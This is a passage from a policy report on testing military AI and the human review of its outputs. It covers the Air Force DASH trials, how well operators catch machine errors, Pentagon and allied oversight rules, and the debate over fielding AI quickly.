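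The department considers test outcomes alone insufficient, because a crew can make the right decision for a bad reason. An operator who rejects a false target only because the image loaded slowly has not shown that they can recognise false targets. Testers therefore need instruments that record where operators direct their attention and what information they have.

How to score these tests is less clear. The guidebook says that measures of human-machine teams are still evolving and that no ready-made measure exists for the effect of explanations. Seven months later, in its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense still called its models and measures of such teams "not yet comprehensive or mature". Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such measures. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) counted more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous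 systems, and argued that testers have to assess trust with the actual users and keep reassessing it. Testers can already measure the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrules, though both are crude measures of teamwork.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-publicised American trials of military planners with AI are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force ran three of these two-week events in 2025. In each, software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat.

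| | Task | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out what could be done about a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster, with machine errors on par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 30 times as many options, with accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September | Write courses of action | Best tool: 97% viable, in under a minute. People: 48% viable, in about 19 minutes |

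DASH 1 came close to a joint trial. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews first worked through a scenario without the tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Because the unaided run always came first, the result reflects both the tools and practice. Practice probably doesn't explain all of a seven-fold change, but it could easily explain a smaller difference in errors.

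In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. The tools ranked their suggestions, so crews could look at only the top few. If they do, the quality of the ranking matters more than the quality of the whole list. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

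Major General Robert Claude gave a less favorable account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People had written three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The comparison also excludes the time needed to find them. If a planner took two minutes to check each of the ten plans, the planner and the AI together would need about 20 minutes. They would still produce more plans per hour than people alone, but the gain would be far smaller than the 400-fold increase in speed before checking.

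DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reported that developers often sat beside the crews and adjusted their tools during the event. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it gave the crews expert help that they wouldn't have in a war.

The DASH 3 figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The account gives no average for the tools, so their overall lead over human planners may be smaller than the figures suggest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed other reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and used unclassified stand-ins for real data.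 The company behind the 97% tool had reworked the briefing material so that its software could process it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

More importantly, the official account gives no viability figure for plans that people made with the AI. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "80% solutions" and said that working with them had increased her trust. Whether that trust was justified depends on how many bad plans the crews caught, which the published results don't include. Suppose a crew reviewed 100 plans from the best tool, caught two of its three bad ones and rejected five good ones. The crew would make six wrong decisions, compared with three for the tool alone. If another good plan were available each time, the five rejections would do little harm, and the crew would still have caught two plans that might have failed.

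In May 2026, the Air Force made the trials more complicated by linking three tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. A captain said that the crew could now finish five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but analysts were still working on the data. If each tool in such a chain were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported that a later event had collected data on workload, but gave no error rates. The trials are good evidence that AI speeds up planning, but weak evidence that crews can catch its mistakes at the new speed.

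### What an operator needs besides training

Testers can also use a joint trial to find out why a catch rate is low, by varying one condition at a time. Time is the easiest to vary. An operator who needs two minutes per output can check 30 an hour. If 120 arrive in that hour, three-quarters go through unchecked. Even if the operator catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check, they will catch only 20% of all errors.

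Operators need independent information to make use of time to review an output. An operator who sees only the label and the confidence score has little basis for choosing which outputs to overrule, and may do no better than the random operator in the table, who raises the joint error to 6.8%. Testers can measure how much the original image or report helps by giving it to some crews and withholding it from others.

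Operators also need authority to refuse. If an operator catches 80% of errors but a superior reverses three out of four refusals, only 20% of errors are stopped, as before. A trial without a commander won't reveal this, so testers should include one, preferably one under pressure to produce targets.

Operators who have enough time and information still need training. Razin and Alexander wrote that the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly jets in 2003 had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, and they blamed the crews' training. For one of those jets, a Tornado, British investigators put more weight on the Patriot battery's missing communications equipment and the one minute its crew had to decide. A trial that varied time, information and training separately could have shown how much each one mattered.

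### Explanations, and answering first

Designers often hope that explanations will make a system easier to check. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people gained more from AI when it explained its outputs. The researchers warned that the result was exploratory and does not show that the explanations caused the gain. Razin and Alexander reviewed studies in which explanations added to operators' workload, confused them or made them rely on the AI too much. Many users trust a system because it gives an explanation, without examining that explanation critically, so even a sham one can reassure them.

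The two findings are compatible. If explanations make people follow AI more often, they will help overall if the AI is usually right, but still do harm when it is wrong. To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, testers have to show it alongside both correct outputs and planted errors.

An interface can instead make people think before they see the answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared simple explanations with three designs of this kind. One had users decide before seeing the AI's advice. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a force that chooses software by asking its users what they like may reject the most effective designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

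Having operators answer before they see the machine's answer gives only partial protection, as the simulated drone strikes showed, but it also helps with testing. Testers can compare the operator's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer on the same case to see how the person and the machine perform separately and together. They would still need some crews with no machine, because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

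### Approval buttons and blame

Critics of military AI argue that a person who presses "approve" may have no real control over the outcome. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a person approved every target, usually after about 20 seconds. Training can make this worse by shifting blame to the operator. After a wrongful attack, a force can say that the operator had completed a course on automation bias and should have known better, while the people who set the pace and bought the software escape attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

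The critics are right that an auditor cannot tell from the approval rate alone how well an operator catches the machine's errors. The operator in the first example approves 96.1% of outputs, and the joint error is 4.9%. Someone who rejected 3.9% of outputs at random would have the same approval rate, but the joint error would be 8.5%.

Planting errors in the machine's outputs can show whether human review works. The review is useful if representative crews, working at the pace of real operations, catch 80% of the planted errors and seldom overrule correct outputs. If they catch only 5%, the force should stop describing the review as a safeguard, because it is a formality.

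The trial result also affects who is to blame for missed errors. If crews catch only 40% of errors in the trial, an operator who misses one in service has done what most of the tested crews would have done. The officials who fielded the system knowing that result accepted the risk. This protects operators only if the trial conditions resemble those of the war. A force that gave its crews ten minutes per target in the trial and 20 seconds in service could use a good result to blame the operators it had rushed, so the trial record should state how much time crews had for each target.

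### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI could check the first much faster than a person could, and Maven's new functions for rechecking targets already work somewhat like this. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

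Systems that learned from similar data may well share errors, even if different companies built them. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit their AI agents, but cautioned that the auditor and the agents might make similar mistakes and that agreement between them did not establish accuracy.

A checker may be most useful for showing operators which cases to review. In 10,000 cases with half the errors shared, the two systems would disagree on 500, and the first would be wrong in 250 of those. An operator who reviewed only the disagreements would have 20 times as long for each, and seeing errors so often should make it much easier to stay alert. If the operator caught 80% of the first system's errors in those cases and wrongly overruled 10% of its correct answers, the joint error would be about 3.3%, compared with 4.9% for the operator who checked everything. Most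 of the remaining errors would be the 250 shared ones, which nobody had reviewed.

The new over-trust would do the damage when operators accept those shared errors. Operators would soon learn that the two systems are nearly always right when they agree, and might treat the agreement as independent confirmation, like the analyst who counts one report four times. They would then be least watchful for the errors that neither machine can catch. Testers can measure this by running the joint trial with and without the checker, and planting errors that both systems are known to miss. In service, a force would have to keep sending people a random sample of the cases on which the machines agree.

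## Who must test and train, and who can stop a system

If a trial shows that crews miss most of a machine's errors, the result helps protect people only if an official who sees it has the power to refuse the system. In the United States, the rules for that official vary in strength. The Pentagon must obey acts of Congress. It must also follow its own directives, instructions and manuals, but it can rewrite them. Doctrine and statements of principle guide its staff without forcing a particular decision.

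Much of what the Pentagon has written about responsible AI is guidance. KJZZ reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, told NPR that the six responsible AI tenets of 2021 were in a memo, not a department instruction. By contrast, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a binding instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under it, programmers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions.

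### From contract to use

The table follows a major American weapon that contains AI.

| Step | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier, and the buyer if it has access | The supplier, and the buyer as far as the contract allows | Procurement officials |
| Development | The programme's own testers | Programme managers and senior acquisition officials | Those officials, and a senior review for many autonomous weapons |
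| Operational testing | The service's test agency, overseen by the Pentagon's test office | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | The official who approves full production |
| Legal review | Lawyers, who rely on other people's tests | Programme officials | Officials who receive a finding that the weapon is unlawful |
| Use | The programme's monitors, if it has any | Whoever the programme chooses | Commanders, and operators if their commanders let them |

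A chatbot or planning tool may not go through several of these steps, because it is not a weapon and may not be part of a major programme. The chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo could start a military operation without having gone through a weapons review.

### What the contract lets testers see

Testers can examine only what the buyer has a right to examine. In the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) called the contract a critical opportunity to turn principles into duties, because it sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove and who is responsible for failures. They argued that a force can't rely on a supplier's assurances about reliability or fairness alone, and needs its own experts or an outside evaluator it trusts.

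Many suppliers now sell AI as a service, which means they run the model on their own computers and keep updating it. If a force rents a launcher detector this way, what its testers can find out depends on the access it has bought.

| Access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The detector's answers | Score it on their own images |
| Training data | Look for leaked test images and missing groups of people |
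| The model | Search for hidden weaknesses and keep old versions for comparison |
| Logs of use | Detect drift and trace an error after an attack |

A buyer can bargain for these rights most easily before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. Suppliers may resist because their data and models are commercial secrets. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring and repairs when a system can't be used ethically. But officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons about buying AI, because their policies did not require them to collect any. A programme could therefore repeat an earlier one's mistake of realising too late that it needed the logs.

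The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers because a supplier could no longer quietly replace a model they had just tested, and they could ask to run their fixed test set on a new model before approving it.

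The same rule takes away a supplier's power to stop a system, which the Pentagon and Anthropic had fought over earlier in the year. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

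The dispute was partly about reliability. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may well know its model's weaknesses better than a buyer who can't inspect it. But a commander can't safely plan an operation around a tool that a company might withdraw, and voters did not choose the company to decide which lawful operations go ahead. Anthropic also could not see how the military was using its model. A government tester with full access to the model and the records of its use would be better able than either side to judge whether the model was reliable enough.

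### The directive on autonomous weapons

The strictest American review applies to autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing. Several senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also requires training operators and commanders in the limits of the weapon's autonomy.

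The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Patriot and Aegis are used this way, and both have shot down friendly aircraft, so an exemption doesn't mean a weapon is safe.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined.

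Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about changes to the directive, but outsiders have no right to be told.

The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. The curriculum is meant to keep staff informed about what current AI can do and where it fails. Officials will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so suppliers and researchers may never see some of them.

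Changes to doctrine can matter as much as the directive, because they affect what happens when nobody has time to decide. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text says that people currently start actions, and foresees systems in which AI starts them and people monitor. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

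An operator's power to refuse an attack is a much weaker check when the AI can start attacks itself than when a person has to start each one. Suppose 120 recommended attacks arrive in an hour and the operator has time to examine 30. If a person has to start each attack, the other 90 do not happen, but if the AI starts them and the operator can only intervene, all 90 go ahead unexamined.

### The Pentagon's test office and Congress

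Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent account of whether weapons work. By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until its operational testing is complete and the director has reported to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is effective. The director has no veto, though, and officials can approve a weapon after a bad report.

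In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's next annual budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. The services' own agencies still run operational tests, but the cuts leave fewer outsiders to question a service's test plan or notice that it has explained a failure away. AI makes this worse, because each major update may need a new test plan and a new reading of the results.

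Congress has mostly given itself ways to monitor military AI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Congress may learn of a poor decision through these provisions, but it would usually have to withhold money or pass another law to reverse it.

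In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do more. It would:

- write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it alone
- require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- give operators a way to intervene, end an action or take manual control
- make the test office responsible for ensuring that systems work against enemies who adapt
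- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The repository could be the most useful of these for training. Public inquiries describe the false alarms that led Patriot and Aegis crews to fire on friendly aircraft, but crews elsewhere may have caught similar alarms in time. Instructors could use those near misses to teach new crews what a false alarm looks like. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would give the test office more work just as the Pentagon was asking for much less money to run it. The committee's draft has no legal force unless it becomes law.

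### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. It set new deadlines and required the department to measure how AI affects its missions. It also created a team that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, so it now matters more whether a testing rule is law or only policy.

The strategy changed the meaning of responsible AI in purchasing. According to GAO, the department is to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to make "objectivity" a primary criterion when buying models. Trump's June memorandum similarly bars agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias".

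Objectivity in this sense is different from fairness as testers measure it. A chatbot that gives balanced answers about American politics could pass a test of political slant but fail a test with matched cases, because it writes weaker performance reviews for women than for men with identical records. A target detector has no political opinions to test, but it may still mistake one population's farm vehicles for military trucks. Officials could define objectivity broadly enough to include such errors, which would give testers a reason to measure them. If they define it only as the absence of ideology, a buyer could meet the criterion without comparing error rates between groups.

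### What the Government Accountability Office found

In its October 2026 report, GAO described a system in which the Pentagon's chief AI office sets policy and provides guidance, while the military services and agencies carry it out and find the staff. Until August 2025, the head of the AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon then placed the office under its research and engineering chief, a step further from the top.

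The 2022 plan listed 64 efforts to put responsible AI into practice, and 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times. The count is a rough measure of progress because some efforts were harder than others. One of the first efforts the services and agencies finished was naming people to lead the others.

Seven of the ten posts in the AI office's Responsible AI Division were empty, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them during the reorganisation. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties during this time that more collaboration could have eased. The council did meet again, but it still had no charter setting out who must do what or how often it should meet.

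GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after it was fielded. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects are too few to represent the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, monitoring is hard to add late, because designers have to build in the recording equipment.

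The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October. GAO can see and publish a programme's results but can't force the Pentagon to act, so it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

### Britain, NATO and India

Britain has made more of its policy mandatory. JSP 936, a directive the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to every defence project that includes AI. In response, each of the ministry's component organisations named a senior officer to ensure compliance, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). This at least gives a worried tester someone to approach. An outside ethics panel reviews draft policies and real cases, but its role is advisory.

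NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021. India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, based on five principles.

| | Force | Fairness | Reliability | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's JSP 936 | Mandatory within the ministry | Mitigate bias and harm | Systems must be reliable, robust and secure | The people involved must understand systems and their outputs |
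| NATO's principles | Political commitment by members | Minimise unintended bias | Test within defined uses throughout a system's life | No separate principle |
| India's framework | Guidance for developers and evaluators | One of the five principles | One of the five principles | Not among the five principles |

None of these principles sets a maximum error rate or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. Goussac and Boulanin recommended that governments publish such limits for suppliers, along with testing protocols and the documents they expect. Suppliers could then build systems to meet the limits, and testers could fail a system without first arguing about what "reliable" means.

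Britain has also shortened its schedules. Since 2024 its procurement model has limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. Goussac and Boulanin found no explanation in the model of how responsible AI fits into the shorter timetable. In November 2025 the ministry began a trial of a shared platform, the AI Model Arena, which scores suppliers' AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. A shared platform could save time, provided suppliers can't train on its test questions.

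### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to decide whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by this addition, but the United States and India have not joined it. Pentagon policy nevertheless requires legal reviews of weapons.

This is the closest international law comes to a duty to examine military AI before using it, but Goussac and Boulanin noted that the treaty does not define its key terms. A missile that chooses its own target is clearly a weapon, but a tool that ranks targets for a person may or may not count as a means of warfare. It is also unclear when an update makes a system new. If developers retrained a drone's target recogniser every week and each version counted as new, lawyers would have to carry out 52 reviews a year.

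Lawyers also depend on testers, because they need a weapon's error rates to judge whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A strict legal review can stop a weapon, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so a careless review may go unnoticed.

### International commitments in late 2026

Governments have made several broader promises, none of them legally binding. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 covers unintended bias, testing throughout a system's life, and training to reduce automation bias, but it has no inspectors or penalties. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. In February 2026 Goussac and Boulanin wrote that workshops among its supporters were continuing.

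The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could lead to stronger rules. But in September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours removing provisions from the draft text, according to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Washington Post report based on three unnamed sources. The deleted passages included requirements that AI systems behave predictably and reliably, and that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack. The meeting was closed, so outsiders can't check the account against a public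 record.

Glavcom noted that the talks were still advisory and that member states would have to approve any binding treaty. Delegations were due to meet again in November to decide whether to move to a formal mandate or a treaty. For now, no international body can stop a country from fielding an untested system.

### Practices that American and Chinese experts accepted

Experts have found it easier to agree than governments have. For nearly two years, academics and former officials from the United States, China, India, Europe and elsewhere discussed how to test military AI. In December 2024 they completed a list of 22 practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises.

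Much of the list matches the Pentagon's advice. Testers should be involved from the start, test under conditions close to those of deployment, and keep testing after the system enters service. They should examine how people and machines work together, and make sure everyone concerned learns the results. Before a force moves a system to a new setting, it should look for new hazards and correct them.

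Governments would find other practices harder to accept. The experts wanted states to publish parts of their testing methods and to consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. They also proposed that states follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, pausing to review any system whose effects are unknown or disputed. The American strategy of January 2026 takes the opposite approach.

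The agreement's participants could not commit their governments, and phrases such as "appropriate handling of edge cases" leave a lot to interpretation. None of the 22 practices in the summary directly requires training operators or comparing errors between groups of people. Even so, the list shows that experts from rival countries can discuss testing methods in some detail without revealing how well their weapons work.

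### The dispute over speed

In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare and said that the pace of war was changing faster than the process meant to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The best evidence for this view comes from Ukraine. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine uses AI to let some drones complete part of an attack without that link. Such an advantage may last only months before the enemy finds a countermeasure. If the jamming changes every six months, a four-month trial leaves a new model only two months of useful service. The Pentagon's traditional process is far slower. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the US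 Air Force received its first one in 2011.

Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Developers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. The government has said it does not plan to regulate military AI, because it fears rules would slow innovation.

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, which shows how much cheap new weapons can matter. The estimate includes drones that people steer throughout, so it does not measure how much AI adds. Goussac and Boulanin cautioned that there is too little precise information to judge the effect of AI in recent wars.

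Critics reply that an untested system can lead to deaths and the loss of military advantage. Rushing the Air Force's "confidently wrong" target recogniser into service would have wasted weapons and endangered civilians. Patriot crews killed three allied airmen after the Army left known faults uncorrected. At Minab, planners worked through target records faster than anyone could check them. The strike on the school shows what can happen when an organisation speeds up one part of its work but not the verification, though it was not a clear failure of AI.

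Three Democratic senators wrote in September 2026 that agencies had put faster adoption ahead of effective governance, Military Times reported. Owen Daniels of CSET argued in the same publication that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly argued that tested systems would spread faster because troops would trust them.

Some of the disagreement is about quantities that neither side has measured. Suppose a drone that resists jamming would save ten soldiers a month, and a two-month trial has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 60 people. The trial would save 12 lives on average, but 20 soldiers would die because of the delay. A two-week trial that is half as likely to find the fault would save six lives on average and lose about five to the delay, so it is the better choice. If the fault would kill 200 people,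 the long trial is better, because it would save 40 lives on average and lose 20, while the short one would save 20 and lose about five. The right amount of testing depends on how much harm an undiscovered fault could do, which is hard to know before testing.

The argument for fielding military AI quickly is most persuasive when errors soon become obvious to the people who can correct them. A Ukrainian crew can often see within minutes that a drone has missed, and the manufacturer may be able to change the software within days. Fast fielding is also reasonable for an office tool whose mistakes are easy to reverse. The argument is much weaker for targeting software used far from the people it affects. The American database had listed the Minab school as a military site for years, and the families living around the school could have reported the error most easily.
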